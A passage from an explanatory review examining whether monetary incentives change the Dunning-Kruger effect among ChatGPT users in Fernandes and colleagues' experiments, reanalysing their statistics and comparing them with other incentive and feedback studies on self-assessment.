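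| **Noise (σ), with 95% interval** | 1.01 (0.84–1.19) | 1.13 (0.93–1.36) | 1.53 (1.18–1.96) |
| **Slope** | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the incentive "did not activate a DKE pattern for participants using AI" (DKE is the Dunning-Kruger effect). In the group without AI, σ was clearly above 1, so by their rule the effect was present despite the payment.

This conclusion is stronger than the results justify. The researchers accepted that σ was above 1 only if the estimated probability that it was 1 or less was at most 2.5%. For the paid ChatGPT users, this probability was 10.1%. That puts the odds at about nine to one that σ was above 1, meaning that these people showed the effect as the researchers defined it. For the unpaid users, the odds were close to even. σ moved in the direction that the inattention hypothesis predicts, but not far enough to rule out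 chance.

The evidence for a difference between the two paid groups is also borderline. The probability that σ was no higher without AI than with it was 2.46%, just under the 2.5% limit. The groups' bias parameters were too close to tell apart.

### Low scorers still overestimated more

Fernandes and colleagues also compared the lowest and highest scorers directly. The lowest scorers overestimated their performance significantly more in all three groups. The difference divided by the spread of people's errors, known as d, was 0.49 for unpaid ChatGPT users, 0.73 for paid ones and 1.42 for paid people without AI.

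The two values for ChatGPT users are probably too low. They match what a shortcut formula gives, but that formula works only when the compared groups are the same size. The first experiment compared 110 low scorers with 22 high scorers, and the second compared 100 with 24. The usual formula gives about 0.65 and 0.92.

The quartile gap was 2.8 questions for unpaid ChatGPT users. Estimated from the test statistics, the gap was roughly 3 questions for paid ChatGPT users and roughly 6 for paid people without AI. So the gap was about half as large with ChatGPT as without it, and payment made no obvious difference among ChatGPT users.

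The slope leads to much the same conclusion. For ChatGPT users, it was 0.41 without payment and 0.44 (0.34 × 3.16 / 2.44) with it. The slope should have fallen if payment had brought the effect back, but it rose by 0.03, well below the standard error of about 0.11.

Some press coverage misreported these results. PsyPost wrote that low and high performers "inflated their scores by similar amounts", but the quartile gaps show that they did not. The bias in the model can be uniform even when low and high performers misjudge their scores by different numbers of questions.

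Live Science went further and wrote that AI "almost reverses" the effect. The idea seems to come from an Aalto University press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which called a finding about AI literacy a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. ChatGPT users who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. But these ratings were almost unrelated to their actual scores on the logic test (−0.06 and −0.04). High scorers overestimated less than low scorers, and a reversal would require the opposite.

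Futurism's *Mind Games* reported the opposite, that AI appears to make the Dunning-Kruger effect "even worse", but then quoted the study's senior author, Robin Welsch, saying that it vanishes. Neither description fits the raw estimates. ChatGPT users at every level overestimated their scores on average. Low scorers overestimated most, but the gap in overestimation between low and high scorers was smaller than among people working alone.

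### What the money may have changed

Payment did not make ChatGPT users' estimates of their own scores more accurate. Users who were promised money overestimated by 3.8 questions, compared with 3.5 for users who were not. If the two samples were otherwise alike, payment is unlikely to have reduced overestimation by more than about a third of a question.

However, people showed some signs of taking the task more seriously when they were paid. ChatGPT users took 52 minutes on average in the paid experiment and 42 in the unpaid one, a difference of 30 seconds per question, though a few people who left the page open could account for some of this. Their final estimates also agreed better with the confidence ratings they had given after each question. The correlation between a person's average confidence and estimated score was 0.46 without payment and 0.62 with it.

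Another correlation is consistent with this. Fernandes and colleagues measured metacognitive sensitivity as the chance that a person had given a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among unpaid ChatGPT users, sensitivity was almost unrelated to overestimation (a correlation of 0.03). Among paid users, people with higher sensitivity overestimated slightly less (−0.16). This is what one would expect if payment led people to use what they knew about their answers. But it is one correlation picked from a large table, and the difference between the two groups is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce.

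Keeping a better running tally of confidence helps only if people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and here they were only slightly so. Average sensitivity was 0.62 in both experiments. Unpaid users were 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones. Paid users were more confident in both, at 86% and 83%, so the gap was, if anything, smaller. Their average confidence of about 85% corresponds to 17 questions out of 20, almost exactly what they estimated, so a paid user who carefully added up her confidence would still have overestimated her score by nearly four questions.

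The inattention hypothesis also requires stronger reasoners to know more about which of their answers are right. The results here don't support that assumption, even among people without AI. In the paid group that worked alone, the correlation between sensitivity and score was 0.01. With ChatGPT, it was 0.03 without payment and 0.09 with it. McIntosh and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.66, but they used 90 visual puzzles. Twenty questions give a crude measure of each person's sensitivity, which would weaken any correlation. Still, if strong reasoners had no better insight into their answers to these logic questions than weak ones, renewed attention would not have produced the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

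### Comparing people from different experiments

The second experiment had no unpaid group. It can show whether paid people assess themselves differently with and without ChatGPT, but measuring the effect of payment requires comparing people across experiments.

In the groups without AI, the bias parameter was 0.23 in the unpaid sample from Jansen and colleagues and 0.75 in the paid group, with intervals that are far apart (0.21 to 0.25 and 0.58 to 0.95). Taken at face value, these figures would mean that paying people for accuracy tripled their bias. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample made the second experiment less precise, but imprecision alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Payment may have contributed, since Ehrlinger and colleagues also saw slightly higher confidence among people with an incentive, but it is more likely that the samples differed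 in other ways as well.

Such differences could also hide an effect of payment among ChatGPT users, or make one appear where there is none. For ChatGPT users, the two experiments at least used the same recruiting website, questions and interface. But the share who had taken the LSAT before rose from 5% to 11%, and the paid users scored slightly higher. The average scores show no sign that paid people failed on purpose, since they did at least as well as unpaid people both with and without AI.

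Even with perfectly matched samples, the comparison could have found only a large change. Judging by the intervals around σ, payment would have had to raise σ from 1.0 to about 1.4 for an 80% chance of a clear difference between the two experiments. That is nearly the 1.53 found among paid people without AI. The experiments are therefore evidence against a full return of the effect, but they provide little evidence about whether it partly returned.

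Fernandes and colleagues chose their sample size by drawing repeated samples from the data of Jansen and colleagues. They found that 250 to 300 people were enough to detect a difference in accuracy between the top and bottom quarters. That calculation used people whose scores varied a good deal, and it did not estimate how many people are needed to detect a change in that difference.

The two groups in the second experiment are not perfectly comparable either. Fernandes and colleagues started with 250 people in each but excluded 43 of those without AI and only 5 of those with it, nearly all because they had finished too fast. This filter easily catches people who work alone and click through the test at random. People who paste every question into ChatGPT and copy out the reply have to wait for the chatbot, so they may take long enough to stay in the sample. The filter therefore probably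 removed a larger share of the careless people from the group without AI.

### Fifty pence for a close match

The payment was also a weak test of whether money could make people monitor themselves. "Closely matched" might mean exactly right or within two questions, and the estimate most likely to earn the payment depends partly on which. Fernandes and colleagues do not report whether participants knew the amount in advance. If they did, it would have looked small next to the roughly £6 that ChatGPT users earned for their time.

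Suppose an estimate counted as a close match if it was within one question of the person's score. Given the average and spread of their errors, about 19% of the paid ChatGPT users would have qualified. If they had all subtracted four from their estimates, removing the average overestimation, about 35% would have. Each person would therefore have earned an extra 8 pence on average, about what Fernandes and colleagues paid for 40 seconds of work.

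A participant could also have won without monitoring her own performance. In the unpaid experiment, 114 of the 246 ChatGPT users scored 14 or 15, so anyone who simply wrote down 14 would have come within one question of her actual score at least 46% of the time, far more often than people did with their own estimates. A payment for accuracy therefore rewards knowing how good ChatGPT is at these questions at least as much as paying attention to one's own answers, and participants had no feedback from which to learn how often the chatbot was wrong.

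Paying everyone in the end did not affect the results, because people had already given their estimates. But the bonus depended on the total score, so people had no direct reason to rate their confidence in individual answers more carefully. The unchanged sensitivity of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence of what paying for accurate confidence ratings would do.

The small size of the bonus matters less for the people without AI. They overestimated by 3.9 questions even though they were promised money, which fits the results of the three experiments from 2008. But their overestimation is weak evidence against the unwillingness hypothesis, because 50 pence is little compensation for admitting to a bad result.

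### What bunched scores do to each measure

ChatGPT made its users' scores more alike. The standard deviation of their scores was 2.44 in the paid experiment, compared with 3.59 for the people who worked alone. When scores vary so little, luck can account for much of the difference between a low scorer and a high one.

A rule called KR-21 gives a quick estimate of a test's reliability from the number of questions (k), the average score (M) and the standard deviation (s):

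reliability = k / (k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M) / (k × s²)]

For the paid ChatGPT users, the reliability is 20/19 × [1 − (13.31 × 6.69) / (20 × 2.44²)], or 0.27. If they had all been equally skilled and all the questions equally hard, luck alone would have given their scores a variance of about 4.5. The actual variance was 6.0, so luck could explain about three-quarters of it. For the paid people without AI, the reliability is 0.64.

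The next table shows the slopes after correcting them for luck using these reliabilities. A corrected slope below 1 means weaker reasoners overestimate more, and one above 1 means stronger reasoners do.

| | Reliability (KR-21) | Observed slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, unpaid** | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| **ChatGPT, paid** | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| **No AI, paid** | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

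This correction gives Fernandes and colleagues limited support, because the effect survives among people without AI and disappears among ChatGPT users. The same reasoning applies to the quartile gaps. The lowest and highest groups of paid ChatGPT users probably scored a little under 5 questions apart. If 73% of that difference was luck, people whose estimates followed their skill perfectly would still have shown a gap of about 3.5 questions, more than the roughly 3 that the paid users showed. Among people without AI, luck would account for roughly 3 of the 6 questions in the gap.

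But a corrected slope of 1.7 is hard to believe, because it would mean that a person's estimate rose by nearly two for every extra question she could really answer. The reliability figure is more likely to be wrong. KR-21 assumes that answers are independent and questions equally hard, which is doubtful when everyone consults the same chatbot. If ChatGPT nearly always got certain questions right and others wrong, luck played a smaller part than the formula implies.

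For the paid ChatGPT users, a reliability of 0.44 would make the corrected slope exactly 1, which would mean no Dunning-Kruger effect. If the reliability was actually 0.6, the slope would be about 0.7 and the effect would remain. Fernandes and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could estimate the reliability from the answers to each question instead of from the totals.

Their own model relies on the same assumption, so its σ for ChatGPT users is also uncertain. Scores that are mostly luck cannot correlate strongly with anything. With a score reliability of 0.27, the observed correlation of 0.09 between sensitivity and score could reflect a true correlation of about 0.17, or more after allowing for errors in measuring sensitivity.

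Chris Dawson of the University of Bath and David de Meza of the London School of Economics take the argument about luck much further in a 2026 paper in *Psychological Review*. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they reanalysed data from thousands of people who had taken such tests and found that the most able were the most overconfident. They argue that the usual pattern appears because researchers sort people by scores that depend partly on luck.

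As part of their approach, Dawson and de Meza sort people by their estimates instead. As 1News' *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026) explains, this keeps unlucky people from being concentrated in the lowest group. But by itself, sorting by estimates creates the opposite illusion. If students drew their estimates from a hat, those with the highest estimates would look the most overconfident, even though they knew no less than the rest. Dawson and de Meza's full analysis allows for randomness in both scores and estimates, so it does not depend on the sorting alone.

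Their criticism applies mainly to Fernandes and colleagues' comparison with people who had no AI. If the effect in those people were an illusion, ChatGPT could not have removed it and payment could not have restored it. The corrected slope of 0.4 suggests that luck in the scores does not fully explain the pattern in the paid group that worked alone. But the correction does not show why that group's estimates followed skill so weakly, and weak insight among low scorers is only one possible reason.

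### Equally skilled and still unaware

Fernandes and colleagues raise another difficulty with their own result. ChatGPT may have made its users about equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they were doing. The lack of a Dunning-Kruger effect would then reflect their similar scores, not more accurate self-assessment by low scorers.

The averages fit this reading well. Paid ChatGPT users got 3.6 more questions right than the people who worked alone, and their estimates were 3.5 higher, so they did better on the test without judging their results any more accurately. On this view, payment would probably not bring back the effect even if it made people monitor themselves, because a chatbot that raises nearly everyone to about the same score leaves few differences in skill for their self-estimates to reflect.

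The researchers also note that people had to consult ChatGPT on every question, whereas outside a study they might ignore it when they felt sure of an answer. Strong reasoners who would have solved the easier questions alone had to look at the chatbot's answer anyway, which may have pulled their results and confidence closer to everyone else's. The experiments also used one kind of question and one chatbot, so a different task could give a different result.

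Papers discussing the study in 2026 have mostly offered theories of its results without new data. Koch accepts that AI flattened the differences between skill groups and proposes that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce. On this account, a weak reasoner using a chatbot feels as confident as anyone because her answers look as good as anyone's. Koch also calls the evidence narrow and asks for replications in coding, writing, medicine and office work. Maier (2026), in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, similarly argues that people's judgement suffers when AI replaces their own thinking and may improve when AI prompts them to check and reflect, but presents this as a framework for later experiments to test.

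An experiment from September 2026 is relevant to whether money is the right way to make people reflect. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most of them practised with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Some of these people earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution. Others saw messages between the exercises about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning.

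The points had no detectable effect on how often people asked for full solutions or on their test results. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full solution and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50%. The rewards were for working without help, so the experiment did not test paying for accurate self-assessment. But if the same holds for self-assessment, telling ChatGPT users how they have been working may do more than offering them 50 pence to make them monitor themselves.

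## Checking the result against other paid experiments

Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT users who were promised a bonus were slightly more confident in their answers than users who weren't, and no better at estimating their scores. The two groups came from different experiments, so the extra confidence may have had nothing to do with the money. But other researchers have found that payment can raise people's confidence in tasks without AI, and that it seldom makes their self-assessments much more accurate.

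Few of these researchers were studying the Dunning-Kruger effect, and they rarely compared low scorers with high scorers. Their experiments are more useful for learning how payment affects self-assessment in general.

### Predicting one's own memory

Bröder and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Mannheim, with 128 and 129 people, using a payment rule that discourages people from forgetting words on purpose. Each person saw 60 German nouns for three seconds each and, after every noun, gave the chance from 0 to 100% that they would recall it. After a short distraction, they had five minutes to type all the words they remembered. Everyone earned money for recalling words. One of two separate groups could also win or lose up to 5 cents per word, depending on their prediction.

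| | Experiment 1, predictions unpaid | Experiment 1, predictions paid | Experiment 2, predictions unpaid | Experiment 2, predictions paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average prediction** | 38% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| **Overconfidence, in percentage points** | 0.5 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| **Gamma** | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Payment did not affect how many words people recalled. Without it, their predictions were almost exactly right on average, and with it they were much too high. (In the second experiment, the difference in average predictions was no longer significant in a further analysis that took account of the features of each word.)

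Gamma measures whether people gave higher predictions to the words they later recalled than to the words they forgot. It is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to recall and 1 if they separate the words perfectly. A gamma of 0.35 means that in a random pair of one recalled and one forgotten word, ignoring ties, the recalled word had the higher prediction about 68% of the time. In the first experiment, payment raised this from 68% to 73%. In the second, it went from 67% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

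The second experiment also showed the words in four sizes. People predicted that they would remember large words better, although size made no difference to recall. If they had only been careless or trying to please the experimenter, payment should have weakened this mistake, but it had no significant effect.

The extra optimism went against participants' interests, since adding 11.5 points to every prediction would have cost someone who recalled 36% of the words about 19 cents in total. The payment rule rewarded exaggeration in both directions, so it doesn't readily explain why the average prediction rose. Bröder and colleagues did not compare people with good and poor memories, so it is unknown whether the worst performers became more overconfident than the rest.

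A general rise in confidence can look like better self-knowledge if people start out too pessimistic. In the German memory experiment from 1987, participants predicted how many words they would recall from each list, and some could win money by being among the six most accurate. According to Bröder and colleagues, those who could win underestimated their recall by 15%, compared with 22% for the others. The prize may have made them think harder, or raised their predictions as payment did in Mannheim.

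### Paying for answers as well as estimates

In *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016) gave 285 students at Kiel University a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

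About half of the students earned €0.50 for each correct answer, €2 for guessing their own score and €2 for guessing the group's average. They learned about the payment for guesses only after handing in their answers, so they couldn't fail on purpose. The students took random seats, but Neyse and colleagues do not describe assigning payment at random.

Paid students got more questions right (4.46 compared with 4.04) and gave higher estimates (5.74 compared with 5.18). Overestimation therefore rose slightly, from 1.14 questions to 1.28, a difference well within chance. The higher estimates may reflect the higher scores. Paying for answers and estimates together makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the €2 on its own.

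A slightly larger share of paid students than unpaid students guessed their score exactly (23% compared with 18%). About 71% of each group overestimated their score, while 6% of paid students underestimated it, compared with 11% of unpaid students. If payment helped anyone, it was probably people who would otherwise have guessed too low.

Low scorers overestimated more than high scorers, whether or not they were paid. Among otherwise similar students, each additional correct answer went with about 0.55 questions less overestimation, so estimates rose by about 0.45 questions. The pattern is partly because nobody can overestimate a perfect score. The analysis fitted a single slope to paid and unpaid students, so it can't show whether payment changed the slope.

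#### A month's income for a correct answer

A €2 prize may be too small to make anyone think much harder. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger rewards on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The rewards were for correct answers, not self-assessment, but the results show how much extra effort can achieve.

Students first answered questions for a flat fee, then worked on a different type of problem for a bonus. Each session was randomly assigned a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

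Students spent 39% longer on each question with the large bonus than with the small one. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48% on two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, but performance did not clearly improve on any of the other tasks. Sixty-eight researchers and students familiar with experimental economics had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% on average.

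One of these tasks was the four-card puzzle on which Kruger and Dunning's weakest students had been overconfident. In its abstract version, 19% of students chose the right cards when offered the small bonus and 14% when offered the large one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was big enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 3 percentage points.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps when people only have to resist a tempting answer, but does little when they don't know how to approach the problem. Someone who reconsiders the bat-and-ball problem can check the answer of 10 cents by adding up the prices. Rereading the card puzzle helps less if they don't understand what would break the rule. The same may be true of finding one's own mistakes, which is roughly the dual-burden account.

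The students were also very confident in their answers to the card puzzles, with an average rating of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 14% solved the abstract version and 57% solved a version about drinking laws. The large bonus hardly changed their confidence. Enke and colleagues also found no robust evidence that students with low college grades or low intelligence test scores responded to the money differently from the rest.

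### Bonus points for predicting an exam

Students care more about exams than about laboratory puzzles, and failing an exam on purpose to win a small bonus would make little sense. *Improving accuracy in predictions about future performance* (Ruthig and Kroke, 2024) reports two experiments in psychology courses at the University of North Dakota. The researchers randomly assigned students to different incentives, and the students then predicted their exam scores a week before the exam.

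In the first experiment, some of the 119 students expected two bonus points if their prediction came within 5% of their score, and others expected to lose two points if it didn't. Students offered the bonus overestimated their scores by 1.9 percentage points, those threatened with the loss by 3.6, and those with neither incentive by 3.2. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment compared bonuses of two and five points with no bonus, and seemed more successful. About 100 students took part in both stages. The predictions in the table follow from the other two columns.

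| | Average prediction | Average exam score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 88.7 | 83.9 | 4.8 |
| **Two points** | 87.7 | 87.5 | 0.3 |
| **Five points** | 88.0 | 86.3 | 1.7 |

Ruthig and Kroke report that the two-point bonus significantly improved accuracy and conclude that suitable incentives can make predictions more accurate. But predictions were almost the same in all three groups. Overestimation was 4.5 points lower with the two-point bonus than without it, and 3.6 of those points came from higher exam scores.

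The bonus is very unlikely to have caused those higher scores by giving students a reason to study. The researchers told them there would be no bonus points as soon as they had written down their predictions, a week before the exam. Thinking about the prediction may have prompted some students to study, but it seems at least as likely that the group just happened to do well. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence that the promise of points made students more realistic.

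According to Bröder and colleagues, higher exam scores rather than lower confidence also explain two other apparent successes. Callender and colleagues (2016) and Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2023) rewarded accurate estimates of real exam results, and students became less overconfident.

Only one classroom study seems to show that incentives helped low performers in particular. Hacker and colleagues (2008) offered college students bonus points for estimating their exam scores more accurately. Ruthig and Kroke write that this improved accuracy among some of the lower-performing students. Bröder and colleagues, however, list the study among those that found no significant effect on calibration, the match between people's estimates and their results. Both descriptions can be right if only part of the class improved.

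The unwillingness hypothesis predicts this, but the finding covers only part of a class, and researchers who look at several subgroups are more likely to find an effect in one of them by chance. Regression to the mean can also shrink low performers' overestimation from one exam to the next, so a fair comparison requires equally weak students who weren't offered a bonus.

Lewine and Sommers (2016) offered up to three points for accuracy and asked for predictions immediately before the exam. Their students had no time left to study more, so a better prediction had to come from better judgment. According to Ruthig and Kroke, these students were hardly more accurate than students who were offered no bonus.

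### Betting on one's rank

Money had a striking effect in *Overconfident* (Hoelzl and Rustichini, 2005). Participants voted on whether a bonus would go to the half of the group that scored better on a vocabulary test or to each person who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. Anyone who expected to finish in the top half should have voted for the test, and everyone else for the die.

The test was easy for some groups and difficult for others, and the bonus was either real or hypothetical. Most people voted for the test in every combination except the difficult test with real money, where only 39% did. Real money seems to have eliminated people's overconfidence and even made them underconfident.

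However, the vote was about rank, and people often place themselves below average on hard tests even when they overestimate their scores. Some may also have preferred the die because they knew its odds exactly. And the overall share of votes doesn't show whether the weakest people judged themselves any better.

In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, Protte (2025) again combined a difficult test with real money, using German speakers online. This time 74% voted for the test. A second version replaced the die with a draw that had exactly 50 winners out of 100 people, in case the varying number of winners had made the die more attractive. In that version, 72% voted for the test.

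Protte replaced the vocabulary test with word analogies, and participants answered 12.8 of 20 correctly on average, compared with about 7 on the original difficult test. Before voting, they had also solved an average of 2.3 of three sample questions, which may have made more of them think they were above average. They still rated the test as harder than Hoelzl and Rustichini's participants had rated theirs, although the older figure is an average over the easy and difficult tests. Everyone in the new experiment played for real money, so it can't show what effect the money had.

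The incentive to vote honestly was also much weaker than the bonus of about £5 suggests. Someone certain to finish in the bottom half would have gained £2.50 on average if the group chose the lottery, but each person cast only one of 100 votes. Even if they expected an even split, their chance of deciding the vote was only about 8%, so voting honestly was worth about 20 pence. In a group of seven, the chance would have been 31%. Hoelzl and Rustichini's groups were small, so their participants had more reason to take the vote seriously.

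Protte's figures imply that more than half of the people who scored below the median voted for the test. They didn't necessarily expect to win, since 41% of the people who predicted that they would do no better than average still voted for it. When asked for their reasons, 26% of the test's supporters said that rewarding merit was right or fair, and 17% wanted the bonus to depend on their own performance instead of luck.

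Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, did not use the vote. Students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada took a maths test and a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes. Before and after each test, they spread ten coins or ten worthless tokens, assigned at random, over ten bands of rank. Those with coins could keep any they had placed in the right band on one of the four occasions. The effect of money differed between populations. Bröder and colleagues mention a similar difference in an older trivia study, where betting made American students more overconfident but left Taiwanese students unchanged. An experiment in one country may therefore be a poor guide to how payment affects people elsewhere.

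### Why payment might raise confidence

Paying for accuracy sometimes raises overconfident people's estimates, even though it gives them a reason to lower them. One possible reason is that people who try harder may feel that they must have done well. Another is wishful thinking, because people want to be right more when money depends on it. A third is the pleasure of betting on oneself, which led people in experiments by Benoît and colleagues to overstate their chances.

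An experiment by Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. The University of Amsterdam describes their paper, *Two sides of the same coin*, in *Monetary incentives influence confidence judgements* (2018). In each round, 24 participants saw two striped patches, judged which had the stronger contrast, and rated their confidence in that choice from 50 to 100%. The stake appeared after the choice but before the rating. In some rounds they could win a euro by rating their confidence accurately, in others they could avoid losing one, and in the rest no money was at stake.

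Confidence was about 4 percentage points higher when people could win a euro than when they could lose one. Effort on the task can't explain this, because people had already made their choice when they saw the stake. The results from Nairobi also count against effort, since students there worked 39% longer without becoming noticeably more confident. (Their ratings were already close to the top of the scale, though, which left little room for a rise.)

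The prospect of a loss lowered confidence, which wishful thinking does not easily explain. Someone who stands to lose a euro should want to be right as much as someone who stands to win one, so wishful thinking should make both more confident.

To test whether the payment rule was responsible, Lebreton and colleagues ran another experiment with 21 people. In one part, the money depended only on whether the choice was correct, so a higher confidence rating was no longer a bet on oneself. Confidence was still nearly 4 points higher for gains than for losses. The pleasure of betting on oneself may add to the effect under some payment rules, but it can't be the whole explanation.

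In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) gave participants a similar task in a brain scanner, with points for correct choices. They describe the same pattern, in which possible gains raise confidence and possible losses lower it.

Bröder and colleagues favour an explanation based on mood, in which the prospect of winning money feels good and people may mistake that feeling for a sign that they are right. They cite Meloy and colleagues (2006), who paid people for giving ranges that were likely to contain the correct answer. Payment made the ranges narrower, so they contained the answer less often, and people's better mood accounted for the change. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence*, also link good mood to overconfidence, using a quiz in which people chose between betting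 on their answers and playing a lottery.

Mood alone would presumably make people more optimistic about everything. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments*, a later set of four experiments, compared people's confidence in their own decisions with their beliefs about things they had not decided. Money affected both, but it affected confidence in their own decisions substantially more. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, likewise report a weaker effect when people don't make a choice. The first paper's explanation is that a possible gain makes people give more weight to evidence for an option they have already chosen, and a possible loss makes them give it less.

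A student estimating her test score is judging a long series of her own choices, so she may be especially prone to this. But the experiments with striped patches measured confidence seconds after each choice, and nobody has shown that the same process affects estimates of a total score.

#### Whether payment can also improve metacognitive sensitivity

Lebreton and colleagues found that people's metacognitive sensitivity improved when money depended on the accuracy of their confidence ratings, but not when it depended only on correct choices. The improvement occurred whether people stood to win or lose money.

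Bröder and colleagues say that Hoven's group failed to replicate this improvement. That seems too harsh, because Hoven's group paid for correct choices, and Lebreton's group had found no improvement with that kind of payment either. The better comparison is with Bröder's experiments, which paid for each prediction. They found a small improvement the first time and no clear one the second.

The inattention hypothesis can be right only if payment improves sensitivity, at least among strong reasoners. Lebreton's results suggest that paying for the confidence ratings themselves might improve sensitivity more than the bonus for ChatGPT users, which depended on their total score. But these results come from a few dozen people making simple visual judgments.

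#### What a general rise in confidence would do to the Dunning-Kruger effect

In Lebreton's first experiment, the prospect of a gain raised confidence by about the same amount whether the difference between the patches was easy or hard to see. If payment raised all students' score estimates by the same number of questions, the quartile gap would not change.

The maximum score complicates this because estimates can't exceed it. The rise in Bröder's experiments was about 10 percentage points, or two questions on a 20-question test. A student who would otherwise estimate 10 can raise her estimate to 12, but one who would estimate 19 can only raise it to 20. The quartile gap would then grow, and a researcher might think that payment had brought back the Dunning-Kruger effect when it had only made everyone more optimistic.

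Possible losses lower confidence, but classroom evidence suggests that giving people the bonus at the start and taking it away if their estimates are wrong might not avoid the problem. In Ruthig and Kroke's study, students who expected to lose two points for an inaccurate prediction overestimated their exam scores by as much as students with nothing at stake.

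## Finding the conditions under which the effect weakens or returns

Paying people for accurate self-assessment has rarely changed the Dunning-Kruger effect by much. Low scorers do judge themselves better, however, after someone tells them how they did last time or teaches them to solve the problems. The effect also looks different on hard tests and on questions with tempting wrong answers. These results help explain when payment could work, because money does little for people who lack the information they need to judge themselves accurately.

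### Feedback

Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009), in *How to undo biased self-assessments*, followed about 50 students through a preparatory semester at an economics institute in Prague, which admits the best of them to its graduate programme. The students came from many countries and at first knew little about one another's abilities. They predicted their microeconomics midterm scores in week 1 and again in week 5, just before the exam. In week 9, after learning their midterm results, they predicted their scores on the final.

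Each time, the student with the most accurate prediction won 500 Czech crowns, about $24, or five hours' pay at the average wage. The prize stayed the same all semester, while the students' information improved.

| | Week 1 (midterm) | Week 5 (midterm) | Week 9 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average overestimation, out of 100** | 33 | 29 | 14 |
| **Slope of predictions on scores** | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
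| **Approximate quartile gap** | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the slopes and the spread of scores, assuming that scores followed a bell curve.

In week 1, students' predictions were almost unrelated to their scores, despite the prize. By week 5, they had done homework and talked to their classmates. They were still nearly as overconfident on average, but the slope relating predictions to scores had more than tripled, so they must have learned something about who was strong and who was weak. The midterm results then halved the average error, perhaps because everyone found out how hard the exams were.

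Krajč and colleagues emphasise that the weakest students improved the most, although they also had the most room to improve. The class had no comparison group without feedback. Seven fewer students took the final than the midterm, and if the missing students were weak and overconfident, the class would have looked more accurate even if no one's self-assessment had improved.

A laboratory experiment with the same students did have a comparison group. The students had three minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and two minutes to work through pairs of countries, picking the one with more people. After each task they estimated their score and rank, with a prize of 500 crowns for the most accurate estimate of each. They did this in week 1 and again in week 9, when the researchers told a random half of them their earlier score and rank and the group's average.

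Students with feedback overestimated their sums by 1.0 on average, and students without it by 1.9. On average, those with feedback estimated their rank almost exactly right in both tasks, while those without it placed themselves 16 percentile points too high on the sums and 20 too high on the countries.

For scores, however, feedback hardly affected the Dunning-Kruger effect itself. The slope for sums was 1.06 with feedback and 0.90 without it, and the slope for countries was 0.56 with feedback and 0.40 without it. Both differences were well within chance. The sums showed little effect even without feedback, since people who have just added up numbers have a fair idea of how many sums they finished. Feedback clearly improved only the slope for rank on the sums, which was 0.72 with feedback and 0.21 without it.

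Krajč and colleagues had too few students to vary both feedback and payment. They varied only feedback, because earlier evidence suggested that incentives mattered less. Their experiments therefore can't show whether feedback would have worked as well without the prize.

Nobody in either experiment ranked themselves in the bottom fifth of the group. Krajč and colleagues suggest that weak students may have feared that their instructor would see the answers, or may have been unable to accept being at the bottom. If so, the offer of five hours' wages didn't fully overcome their unwillingness to rank themselves low. But people who are unsure of their rank also have good reason to avoid extreme guesses. In the published version, *Are the unskilled doomed to remain unaware?*, Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann (2012) conclude that feedback corrects estimates of scores more evenly than estimates of rank,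 and attribute low scorers' remaining errors in rank partly to self-image.

#### People who already know how good they are

If low scorers overestimate themselves because they lack information, the effect should disappear among people who have plenty of it. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, tested this at a bridge club over two months. Players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how they compared with the other members, and their memories of past results were unbiased. They still predicted better results than they got, especially the weaker players, and the feedback didn't correct this.

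Simons concludes that the effect doesn't require low scorers to know less about themselves. A player can know that she usually finishes near the bottom and still expect to do better this time. He also describes an earlier study in which Park and Santos-Pinto paid chess players according to how accurately they predicted their tournament results. The weaker players were again more overconfident.

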